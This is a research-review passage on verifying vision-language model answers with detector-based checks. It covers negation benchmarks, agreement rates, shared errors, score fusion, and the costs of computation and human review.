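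Leong and colleagues tried SAM 3 only for finding people, and it did worse than Grounding DINO with the language model's nouns. The objects in those descriptions are normally in the picture, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a presence score would work for a constraint like "no toaster".

SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, with one or two attributes at most. Carion and colleagues report that it does poorly on specialised concepts it was not trained for, such as aircraft types and medical terms. Unless the model is trained further, a low presence score for a finding on an X-ray would be weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

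### Disagreements that people inspected

Leong and colleagues describe four NegBench questions on which the check and InternVL 2.0 chose different captions. The benchmark's official answer was wrong on two of them. One wrong answer relied on a carrot that is not in the photograph, and InternVL made the same mistake. Grounding DINO found no carrot on the table, so the check chose the right caption. The other wrong answer involved the half-hidden bus that only the detector found.

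The third photograph shows a man using the tray table on the seat in front of him. The detector labelled it a dining table, but the human annotator had not. In the fourth, the detector wrongly labelled a desk as a dining table.

The two tables show that whether an object is present can depend on how broadly someone uses a word. A higher threshold might remove the desk, but it can't determine whether a seat-back table is a dining table. A person can judge both cases quickly from the boxes. The carrot takes longer because it has no box, so the person has to search the photograph.

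Leong and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often the check is right in a disagreement. But the cases do show that the benchmark itself may be wrong when it counts something as an error, especially if the object is small or partly hidden.

### Altered images

In another experiment, Leong and colleagues masked one critical object by hand in each of 100 images and repeated the person-finding task. Accuracy fell from 91% to 60% for Qwen3-VL and from 82% to 41% for the check. The rate at which the two agreed also fell, from 80% to 57%.

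A large drop is not necessarily a fault, because a procedure that relies on a guitar mentioned in the description should lose its evidence when the guitar is no longer visible. Qwen3-VL may have used other details in the description or guessed well from the rest of the scene. The check still has to choose someone, which is a problem when that evidence is missing. It may also accept a doubtful box around another object as the guitar, which would count in favour of the wrong person.

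*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) added generated objects to images at random positions on roads. In some scenes, detectors often missed objects in certain parts of the image but never in other parts. Results also varied between prompts with similar meanings.

Repeating a search may do little to confirm that an object is absent. If the detector has a blind spot in one corner of a scene, it will probably miss an object there in all ten of ten nearly identical frames from a fixed camera. Searching with several names for the object, or from another angle, would be a better test.

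### When presence is not enough

Even a perfect list of the objects in an image may not show whether a sentence is true if the sentence denies something other than an object's existence. In NegRefCOCOg, CLIP has to choose between two regions that show the same kind of object. For "silver refrigerator that is not open", both regions show a refrigerator, so detecting a refrigerator doesn't identify the correct region.

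Pokhrel and colleagues' method subtracts each region's score for the denied claim. The table shows the method's accuracy for each kind of claim when either NegSplit (the version trained from scratch) or a set of hand-written rules parses the phrase. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the phrase denies | Example of the kind | Phrases | CLIP | Method with NegSplit | Method with hand-written rules |
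|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | a room with no chair | 246 | 61.0% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| Attribute or state | a bird that is not fully visible | 58 | 56.9% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Event | a skier not looking at the camera | 83 | 51.8% | 61.5% | 72.3% |
| Relation | a fruit not in a bowl | 22 | 45.5% | 63.6% | 59.1% |
| Other | – | 31 | 61.3% | 71.0% | 58.1% |

The results for single categories are very uncertain because they are based on few phrases. On relations, the method got 14 answers right and CLIP with NegSplit's parses got 10. The method's overall gain is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 9.8, so it may not be a real improvement. The low score on attributes is uncertain too, but it gives no reason to think that the method can handle attributes.

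A detector would help most with the first category, but it would have to search the right part of the image. In a photograph of two men, one wearing a hat, a search of the whole image finds a hat. That doesn't make "the man without a hat" false, because the hat belongs to the other man. The check would have to search each man's region separately.

The other categories require different evidence. A detector can find a skier, but determining where the skier is looking requires examining the face. It can find a refrigerator, but checking whether the door is open requires evidence of the refrigerator's state. For a fruit and a bowl, the check must detect both objects and test how they are arranged.

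### Holding and wearing

For people and their belongings, Leong and colleagues measure the share of the object's box that lies inside the person's box. This is a weak substitute for "holding" or "wearing", because a box is a rectangle that also includes whatever else is in the area around an object. A hat on a man's head and a hat in his hand can both lie entirely inside his box, so "wearing a hat" and "holding a hat" get the same score.

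The measure can also favour the wrong person. Suppose a man is holding an open umbrella whose box is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. Most of the umbrella is above him, and his box covers only a 60-by-50-pixel part of it. A taller woman is standing behind him, and her box covers an 80-by-100-pixel part. The overlaps are

$$\frac{60\times 50}{200\times 100}=0.15\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{80\times 100}{200\times 100}=0.40$$

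so the umbrella counts more for her than for him. For "the person not holding the umbrella", a rule that subtracted the overlap from 1 would give him 0.85 and her 0.60, and so choose the man who is holding it.

Overlap can still be a useful clue. When people drew the object boxes, the check made only two errors on 100 short descriptions. Many of these descriptions mention clothing, which usually lies inside its wearer's box, and the check also compares each person with the whole description.

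Crowded scenes require more precise evidence than bounding boxes. SAM 3 can outline objects pixel by pixel, which removes the empty corners of the boxes. A depth model like the one in VIRO can help distinguish a person beside an umbrella from one far behind it, but neither model shows who is holding the umbrella.

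## What agreement between model and check is worth

The check makes mistakes, and so does the model it tests. But they reach their answers in different ways, so an answer that both give should be more reliable than either answer alone. Leong and colleagues measure how often the two match with the agreement rate, which they call the Consistency Rate:

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which both give the same answer}}{\text{all cases}}$$

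On a four-choice question, two answers count as the same if they pick the same caption. When the task is to find a person, they count as the same if the two boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so nobody has to label the images.

For a new task, Leong and colleagues propose choosing the model that agrees most often with the check and having a person review the cases where the two disagree. They also add the two sets of scores to reach one decision, a step called fusion.

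*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) had already estimated image classifiers' accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures from how often pairs of them agreed. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warned that such estimates are too high when the classifiers rely on the same misleading pattern, because they then agree on wrong answers too.

### Choosing a model without labels

Leong and colleagues compared agreement rates with true accuracy for their eleven models. On each of the three benchmarks, the model with the highest agreement rate was also the most accurate. Someone without labels who chose by agreement rate alone would have correctly picked InternVL 3.0 for the negation questions and Qwen3-VL for finding people.

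The rest of the ranking was usually right as well. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was about 0.9 or higher everywhere except on the COCO questions, where it was 0.67. This means that the agreement rate put 9 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the wrong order. Five of those nine errors are among the five most accurate models:

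| Model | Accuracy (rank) | Agreement rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 3.0 | 93.2% (1) | 72.6% (1) |
| InternVL 2.5 | 91.2% (2) | 70.4% (4) |
| InternVL 3.5 | 84.3% (3) | 65.8% (7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.7% (4) | 71.1% (3) |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.5% (5) | 71.3% (2) |

Among these five models, the agreement rate ranked five of the ten pairs correctly, no better than chance. The overall correlation is still high because the other models are much worse, and it is easy to tell a model that scores 93% from one that scores 24%.

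The five models in the table are also the ones that are more accurate than the check, which is right on 75.8% of the COCO questions. A perfect model would agree with the check on only 75.8% of them, since it would differ wherever the check is wrong, while a model that copied the check would agree on 100%. So a model can raise its agreement rate by being right more often or by making the same mistakes as the check, and the rate doesn't show which.

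Language models that judge other language models have the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

We can estimate how much the shared mistakes matter here. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$ and the check with probability $c$, their errors are independent, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong captions. They should then agree on a share

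$$ac+\frac{(1-a)(1-c)}{3}$$

of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a baseline of this kind to measure how similar two models are. Here it predicts 65% for InternVL 3.5 and 61% for Qwen3-VL, which is the right order. The actual rates are 66% and 71%. Qwen3-VL overtakes InternVL 3.5 only because it agrees with the check far more often than an unrelated model of its accuracy would.

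The same calculation puts all four InternVL models within two percentage points of the baseline. Gemma-3, LLaVA-1.5 and the three newer Qwen models are 8 to 12 points above it. It isn't clear why the models differ, but the cause can't be a Qwen model in the check, because the check used Mistral to extract the nouns.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias among language models. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

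Models can also be ranked without building a check. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used the probabilities that multimodal models assign to their own words, on the theory that better models are more confident. Ranking models by their least certain word gave an average rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.76 across nine benchmarks. The agreement rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 on the COCO questions and higher elsewhere, though with different models and tasks.

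Tu and colleagues also ranked the models using just 50 labelled examples. This worked better than ranking them by confidence on two benchmarks (0.92 against 0.82 and 0.98 against 0.93), slightly worse on a third (0.89 against 0.92) and much worse on a fourth (0.35 against 0.56). Leong and colleagues didn't compare the agreement rate with a small labelled sample, the obvious alternative for anyone with an hour to label images.

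### When they agree and when they disagree

An overall rate says little about a single answer. For that, we need to know how often the model and the check are right together. Leong and colleagues published these figures for four models on the COCO questions:

| Model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the check right | Both wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% | 11.2% | 24.8% | 13.1% | 58.1% |
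| Gemma-3 | 59.2% | 12.8% | 16.6% | 11.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.5% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 71.1% |
| InternVL 3.0 | 71.8% | 21.4% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 72.6% |

(Their text attributes the last row to Qwen3-VL, but the accuracy of 93% is InternVL 3.0's.)

When the model and the check are both wrong, they may have chosen the same wrong caption or different ones. InternVL 3.0 and the check agree on 72.6% of the questions and are both right on 71.8%, so they choose the same wrong caption on about 0.8%. When they agree, the answer is right 71.8 / 72.6 ≈ 99% of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for all four models.

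| Model | Right when they agree | Model right when they disagree | Check right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94% | 52% | 32% |
| InternVL 3.0 | 99% | 78% | 15% |

For all four models, agreement with the check is good evidence that an answer is right. Leong and colleagues found that when model and check agreed, the answer was right about 92% of the time, averaged across all the models and tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If we accept only answers that match the check's, the gain is 26 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 6 for InternVL 3.0, which had little room to improve.

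The meaning of a disagreement depends much more on the model. Replacing InternVL 3.0's answer with the check's whenever the two disagree would correct 4.0% of the answers and make 21.4% wrong. Accuracy would fall from 93.2% to 75.8%, the check's own accuracy. The same rule would raise LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 62.1% to 75.8%. Letting the check override a model therefore makes sense only if the model is known to be less accurate than the check.

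The agreement rate doesn't show whether the model or the check is more accurate. Gemma-3 agrees with the check on 67% of the questions and InternVL 3.5 on 66%, but Gemma-3 is less accurate than the check and InternVL 3.5 is more accurate.

Having a person review the disagreements is safer. With InternVL 3.0, the reviewer would look at about 1,620 of the 5,914 questions and find about 350 of the model's 400 mistakes, leaving about 50 among the answers where the model and the check agreed. With Gemma-3, the reviewer would look at about 1,940 questions, and about 470 mistakes would remain.

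The review becomes less efficient as models improve. If a model were right 99% of the time, this check would still disagree with it on about a quarter of the questions, and the model would be wrong on at most about one in 25 of those. A better check would help, and so might a signal that is easier to compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second language model read the first one's answer and measures how improbable the words are under the second model. On text questions, this identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

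### Mistakes they share

If the errors of Gemma-3 and the check were independent, both would be wrong on 28.0% × 24.2% ≈ 6.8% of the questions. The actual figure is 11.4%. The other models also share more errors with the check than independence predicts:

| Model | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, actual | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.2% | 13.1% | 54% |
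| Gemma-3 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4% | 9.1% | 50% |
| InternVL 3.0 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 28% |

The first and last columns are again calculated from the published figures. With three wrong captions to choose from, two unrelated procedures would pick the same one a third of the time. InternVL 3.0 and the check agree slightly less often than that, but Gemma-3 and the check agree more than twice as often. For comparison, Kim and Garg's group found that pairs of language models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on questions with three wrong options, and that more accurate models had more similar errors.

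How much agreement is worth depends heavily on whether wrong answers cluster. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a wrong answer can reach high agreement only if most of the errors fall on that answer. If wrong answers are spread widely, even modest agreement is strong evidence of correctness.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, shows how well agreement can work when errors do spread out. One language model produced twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways to select the best. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, taking the model's most common answer gave 36.7% accuracy, while choosing the answer on which four independently trained models agreed gave 56.7%. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. If a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer with probability $s$, then the probability that all $M$ models agree on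 it is

$$s^M\times P(\text{all } M \text{ models are wrong})$$

Liu measured how often all four models agreed on a wrong answer. They never did on the competition problems, but they did on 3.0% of a set of graduate science questions and 14.3% of a broad knowledge test. Comparing a model with its check involves only two systems instead of four, so shared mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

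A model and its check might fail together because the input is hard, even if the two systems have nothing in common. For example, any system would find it hard to recognise a bus that is mostly hidden behind a car. The two might also have learned the same mistake. Leong and colleagues expect them to agree because they learned from overlapping public datasets, but that overlap could equally give them the same blind spots. In their account, agreement falls on unfamiliar tasks because both systems fail, but the two could fail in the same way and still agree.

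Leong and colleagues did examine such cases by hand. The validation set of HC-RefCOCOg has 1,776 descriptions of people, and Qwen3-VL agreed with the check on about 1,250 of them. The official annotation counted 59 of those shared answers as wrong, or 4.7%. For InternVL 2.5 it was 52, or 4.4%. They sorted these cases by cause:

| Cause | Qwen3-VL | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor official annotation | 52% | 46% |
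| Bias shared by model and check | 32% | 44% |
| Error by the check | 15% | 10% |

In one case of poor annotation, the official box covers only a woman's upper body, while the model and the check both drew a box around all of her. In a case of shared bias, both chose the man on the left, although the description was of the man on the right. About half of the shared "errors" may be acceptable answers, like the first case. The dangerous errors are the other half, which make up around 2% of the cases in which model and check agree.

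Errors in the official answers probably affect the COCO questions too. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled 500 COCO images used to test for object hallucination. Of the objects officially marked as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were unclear. Of those marked as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were unclear. Alhamoud and colleagues took the objects for their COCO questions from COCO's annotations, and used a detector to confirm absences only for datasets without such annotations.

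Correcting labels can also change how models rank. InternVL 2.5, at the size Leong and colleagues tested, fell from fourth to twelfth of 17 models when Neuhaus and Hein corrected their labels. Some of the agreement rate's apparent ranking errors on COCO could therefore come from errors in the label-based ranking it is compared with.

### A detector or a second vision-language model

A second opinion from another vision-language model is unlikely to be fully independent of the first. Bugaud (2026) tested 17 such models in *Hidden Clones*. On one benchmark, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 if they belonged to the same family, such as Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 if they did not. All 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the most accurate model was right but the others outvoted it.

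The check does better by this measure. The four-way table puts its correlation with the models on the COCO questions between 0.11 (InternVL 3.0) and 0.28 (Qwen2.5-VL). The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also reports low correlations between models of different architectures on college-level questions. Still, the comparison suggests that a detector can be a more independent check on a model than another model of the same general type.

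Studies of errors also suggest that different models can fail in the same way. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When two of them got the same question wrong, they made the same type of mistake 71% to 76% of the time. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three separately trained models confidently chose the same wrong answer while making little use of the image. A detector that has to draw a box around a toaster is probably less prone to errors that come from neglecting the image, though it makes other kinds.

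### Adding the scores

Fusion uses the two sets of scores even when the answers differ. The model and the check express confidence on different scales, so Leong and colleagues first adjust for this. They take the cases in which the two agree and calculate the average confidence of each, $\mu_M$ for the model and $\mu_C$ for the check. The combined score for an answer $D$ is then

$$P_F(D)=P_M(D)+\frac{\mu_M}{\mu_C}\,P_C(D)$$

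In an invented example, the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, so the check's scores count 1.5 times. The model gives caption A 0.55 and caption B 0.40, while the check gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The totals are 1.00 for A and 1.30 for B, so B wins. If the model had been more confident, giving A 0.95 and B 0.05, A would have won by 1.40 to 0.95. For finding people, the formula also includes how much the boxes overlap.

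These are some of the results on the COCO questions, where the check alone scores 75.8%:

| Model | Alone | With fusion |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| InternVL 3.0 | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 84.3% | 93.2% |
| InternVL 2.0 | 48.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 24.3% | 62.5% |

Fusion helped InternVL 2.5 and 3.0 even though the check is far less accurate than they are, and letting it override them would have made them much worse. This is the best argument for keeping a mediocre check. All four InternVL models gained, and their agreement with the check was the closest to what independence predicts. That makes sense, because a check adds most when its mistakes differ from the model's.

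The models' confidence scores probably also matter. Leong and colleagues ask each model to give a percentage for every caption. If LLaVA-1.5 always gives its chosen caption nearly 100%, the check can hardly ever outweigh it, which would explain why fusion changed nothing. By contrast, InternVL 2.0's percentages may contain useful information even when its first choice is wrong.

Fusion can also be worse than using the check alone. Six of the eleven models are less accurate than the check on the COCO questions, and only one of them, InternVL 2.0, exceeded the check's 75.8% after fusion. On the long descriptions of HC-RefLoCo, fusion raised Gemma-3 from 9% to about 43%, but the check alone scored over 80%. The formula puts the model's and the check's confidence on the same scale regardless of their accuracy, so a confident but inaccurate model has too much influence.

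Leong and colleagues suggest a way to tell without labels whether the model or the check is more accurate: count how many of each one's answers fusion changes, and favor the one with fewer changes. On the VOC2007 questions, fusion changed 41.3% of InternVL 2.0's answers and 6.7% of the check's, and the check was more accurate. With InternVL 2.5, fusion changed 8.0% of the model's answers and 11.3% of the check's, and the model was more accurate. LLaVA-1.5 looks like a counterexample, because fusion left its accuracy on the COCO questions unchanged and so probably changed few or none of its answers, yet the check is 14 points more accurate.

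Fusion helps a very strong model less. On HC-RefLoCo, it lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.9%. But it made the boxes more exact, raising accuracy from 62.8% to 66.0% when the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes had to cover at least 90% of their combined area.

### A tested model inside the check

The check on HC-RefLoCo relies partly on InternVL 2.0, which could inflate that model's agreement rate. Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models as solvers and verifiers of text problems, and found that verification helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the solver and verifier came from different model families.

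Leong and colleagues repeated the test with EvaCLIP instead of InternVL 2.0 as the check, and the agreement rates ranked all eleven models in the same order. InternVL 2.0's rate fell by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate for Qwen2.5-VL, which is about equally accurate, fell by 10.6, so most of the drop must come from EvaCLIP being worse at this task. The results show no sign that InternVL 2.0 benefited from checking itself. The check rates people against one sentence at a time, while the model under test draws a box from the full description, and this difference may be enough to prevent such a benefit.

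### What would settle the question

The quickest test would be to relabel the COCO questions on which a model and the check agree but the official answer differs. For InternVL 3.0 there are only about 50. Several people should judge them without seeing any of the existing answers. They should also judge a random sample of the other questions, because an official answer can be wrong even when the model and the check both agree with it. This would show how many of the apparent shared errors are real and how many are mistakes in the official answers.

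To test whether shared training data causes the shared errors, researchers would need new photographs, taken after the models and the detector were trained. They could build two checks of similar accuracy, one with a detector whose training data overlaps heavily with the models' and one with as little overlap as possible. If the second check shares fewer errors with the models on images of equal difficulty, the overlap is the cause. The test should include the strongest models available, because the existing test covers only fairly small ones. Researchers could also use the same images to find out whether the agreement rate ranks those models better than 50 labelled examples do.

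## What the check costs

An explicit check takes computing time for extraction and detection, as well as a reviewer's time. Researchers have timed these steps on different graphics cards, so the figures are more useful for seeing where the time goes within one system than for comparing the speed of different systems.

### Reading the sentence

Leong and colleagues ran their check on two RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer GPUs from 2018. For each NegBench item, Mistral took 1.80 seconds to extract the nouns and Grounding DINO took 0.76 seconds to search for them. At 2.56 seconds per item, the 5,914 COCO questions would take about four hours. The check doesn't need the vision model's answer, so it can run at the same time as the model on separate hardware, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

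Finding a person requires a third step, in which EvaCLIP compares each cut-out person with the text. This took 1.45 seconds for short descriptions and 6.88 seconds for long ones, where it compares every person with every sentence. The main results on long descriptions used InternVL 2.0 for this step, so the 6.88-second figure doesn't apply to them.

Park and colleagues timed VIRO and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. VIRO took 12.92 seconds per query, 12.21 to write the program and 0.71 to run it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which finds more of the targets, answered directly in 9.39 seconds.

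A faster language model removes most of the delay:

| Model that writes VIRO's program | Writing time | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, on the A6000 | 12.21 s | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, on the A6000 | 2.07 s | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, on a remote server | 1.37 s | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o, on a remote server | 1.06 s | 72.3% |

With GPT-4o, the total falls to 1.77 seconds, but this figure depends on the provider's hardware, and the user has to pay for each request. VIRO can use the small Llama model because its programs are simple. With Llama, VIRO failed to produce a usable result for 0.34% of the RefCOCOg expressions, compared with 42% for ViperGPT and 55% for NAVER.

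NAES doesn't use a large language model. Its splitter has about 2 million parameters and takes 1.4 milliseconds per COCO question on an RTX A6000, which is over a thousand times faster than Mistral. The two ran on different cards, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. For captions as simple as NegBench's, a large language model seems unnecessary.

Pokhrel and colleagues found that NAES takes 4.6 times as long as plain CLIP on multiple-choice questions (41.9 milliseconds instead of 9.1). About 60% of that time goes to encoding 15 versions of the photograph: the whole image, its 13 sections and a mirror image. In retrieval, where the image vectors already exist, NAES takes only 1.7 times as long as CLIP (5.3 milliseconds instead of 3.2). These times exclude loading the models and initially encoding the collection.

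### One extraction for many images

The extracted list or program depends only on the text, so someone searching many images with the same query needs to produce it only once. If writing it takes $T_{\text{write}}$ seconds and running it on one image takes $T_{\text{run}}$, the total for $N$ images is

$$T=T_{\text{write}}+N\,T_{\text{run}}$$

VIRO takes 12.21 seconds once, plus 0.71 seconds per image. That comes to 12.92 seconds for one image and about 722 seconds, or 12 minutes, for 1,000 images, so the average per image falls from 12.92 seconds to 0.72.

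NAVER and HYDRA do their planning again for every image, so their total is $N(T_{\text{write}}+T_{\text{run}})$. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes no program but has to process the query afresh with each image. The table applies these formulas to Park and colleagues' times on the A6000:

| System | Once per query | For each image | 1 image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIRO | 12.21 s | 0.71 s | 13 s | 12 minutes |
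| ViperGPT | 28.70 s | 1.49 s | 30 s | 25 minutes |
| NAVER | – | 7.74 s | 8 s | 2.2 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | 9.39 s | 9 s | 2.6 hours |
| HYDRA | – | 37.06 s | 37 s | 10.3 hours |

NAVER and Qwen are faster than VIRO for one image, but VIRO is faster for two, taking 13.6 seconds compared with 15.5 for NAVER and 18.8 for Qwen. When the target is missing, VIRO's program stops early, which reduces the running time from 0.58 to 0.52 seconds per image. The saving is small, presumably because the detector still has to run before the program can stop.

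Reuse saves nothing when every image comes with a new text. A benchmark like NegBench, or a service that checks captions as a model writes them, needs a new extraction for each caption. With 1,000 different descriptions, VIRO's time would rise from 12 minutes to 3.6 hours, an hour longer than Qwen's. If GPT-4o wrote the programs, VIRO would take about half an hour.

Even for one query, running a detector on every image is impractical for a very large collection. At 0.71 seconds each, a million photographs would take VIRO more than eight days on one GPU. Grounding DINO uses the words of the query while it processes each image, so it can't process the collection in advance. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, which allows the images to be encoded before there is a query.

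A practical compromise is to check only CLIP's best candidates. In retrieval, NAES applies its adjustment for the denied object only to the 50 best matches. VIRO would take about 48 seconds to check 50 images. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP should search only for "a kitchen". If all 50 kitchens had a toaster, the search would have to continue down the ranking.

### An estimate for industrial use

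*CAPSTONE* (Hossain, Ridoy and colleagues, 2025), a system designed for companies, gives some idea of the cost in money. It uses separate vision models to detect objects, poses, written text, depth and colours. A fixed procedure turns the results into a written description, and a language model answers questions from that description without access to the image. This separates perception from reasoning much as an explicit check does, although CAPSTONE doesn't extract constraints from the question or test another model's answer.

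They estimated what it would cost to process a billion images, assuming $1 per hour for an unspecified GPU:

| System | Time per image | Cost per billion images |
|---|---|---|
| CAPSTONE with a 3-billion-parameter language model | 60.9 ms | $17,275 |
| Vision-language model, 3 billion parameters | 66.3 ms | $18,396 |
| Vision-language model, 8 billion parameters | about 95 ms | $26,455 |

CAPSTONE takes only 6% less time than the smaller model, and the difference is less than the variation between measurements (±8.8 milliseconds for CAPSTONE and ±6.3 for the model). The estimate also looks too low. The 60.9-millisecond total includes object detection, pose, text recognition and the language model, but not the depth model. The language model's share is 43.3 milliseconds, which at its measured speed is enough for about five tokens, or word pieces. That allows a "yes" or "no", but not the step-by-step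 reasoning behind CAPSTONE's best results on questions about spatial relations.

The accuracy figures come from language models of different sizes than the price estimate is based on. On yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, CAPSTONE was right 86% to 87% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter language model, about the same as the best vision-language models in the comparison. With models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, it was right between 53% and 77% of the time. A company therefore can't assume it would get the higher accuracy at the estimated price.

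Hossain and colleagues traced each error on 100 of these questions to its source. CAPSTONE answered 90 correctly and Qwen2.5-VL answered 88, too small a difference to mean much. Six of CAPSTONE's ten errors came from the vision models, three from the language model, and one from both. In one case, the vision models detected two people standing, but the language model answered that the image contained no people.

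A fixed rule like Leong and colleagues' would not have ignored those detections, and it takes almost no time to run. By the same estimate, object detection alone costs about $2,400 per billion images, a seventh of CAPSTONE's total. It may be better to leave out the language model when the question is only whether an object is present. Extra vision models aren't always worth their cost either. On the questions about spatial relations, removing the depth model raised accuracy from 50.7% to 57.3%, probably because its estimates were unreliable.

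These are benchmark results and estimates, not measurements from a company that uses the system. They don't include the cost of maintaining several models or dealing with wrong answers.

### Memory, data and new rules

Every additional model takes up memory. VIRO's vision models need 9.7 GB, compared with 21.8 GB for HYDRA's, 29.9 GB for NAVER's and 35.0 GB for ViperGPT's. Unlike VIRO, the other three include a multimodal language model.

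These figures exclude the language model that writes the programs. Park and colleagues used a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B that stores most weights in four bits each, but its 72 billion weights still take up about 36 GB. Together with VIRO's vision models, they nearly fill a 48 GB card. Since VIRO writes its program before processing any image, a user could remove the language model from memory before starting a long search.

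Setting thresholds requires data. VIRO used 5,000 pictures to set its separate thresholds, which also make it miss some real targets. NAES used 300,000 for the reference value it applies to hybrid captions, and Pokhrel and colleagues also trained the splitter on 181,734 artificial sentences. Nobody had to label the data for NAES by hand. Leong and colleagues' check needs no such data because it uses the detector's scores as they are.

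Someone also has to write a prompt and a rule for each new kind of task, as Leong and colleagues did for their three tasks. They suggest that users who know which facts matter for a task could use AI tools to help choose the models, write the prompt and program the rule. That would reduce the work, but the user would still have to test the result.

Park and colleagues adapted VIRO to GQA, a collection of questions about images, by adding two operators. One asks a vision-language model a question, and the other crops the image in a given direction. They wrote code for both and described them in the language model's instructions, without retraining anything. This version answered 45.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for ViperGPT and 47.9% for HYDRA, which uses a trained controller. Someone who asks a multimodal language model directly may only need to reword the prompt to switch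 to a new task.

### A review budget

The largest cost may be the people who look at the flagged cases. InternVL 3.0 and the check disagreed on about 27% of the COCO questions. Suppose a company has 10,000 similar answers to check, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each disagreement and always decides correctly. (The time is invented.) The reviewer would have about 2,740 cases to look at:

$$2{,}740\times 20\ \text{seconds}\approx 15\ \text{hours}$$

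InternVL 3.0 would have made about 680 mistakes in 10,000 answers. With the check, the reviewer would find about 600 of them, or one every minute and a half. Reviewing all 10,000 answers would find the other 80 too, but it would take 56 hours, or about five minutes per mistake. The check therefore lets the reviewer find mistakes more than three times as fast.

The computing would cost much less than the reviewer. At 2.56 seconds per answer, the check would occupy Leong and colleagues' two cards for about seven hours, which would cost $14 at $1 per card per hour. The reviewer would cost about $460 at $30 an hour. Faster extraction would therefore hardly change the total, but a more accurate detector could reduce it by causing fewer false alarms.

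A company could also use fusion instead of the reviewer. At the accuracy InternVL 3.0 reached with fusion on the COCO questions, about 440 of the 10,000 answers would be wrong, compared with about 80 with the reviewer. The 15 hours of work would prevent about 360 more mistakes than fusion, at a little over a dollar each. That is probably too much for sorting holiday photographs, but very little if a mistake means an inspector overlooks a missing safety barrier.
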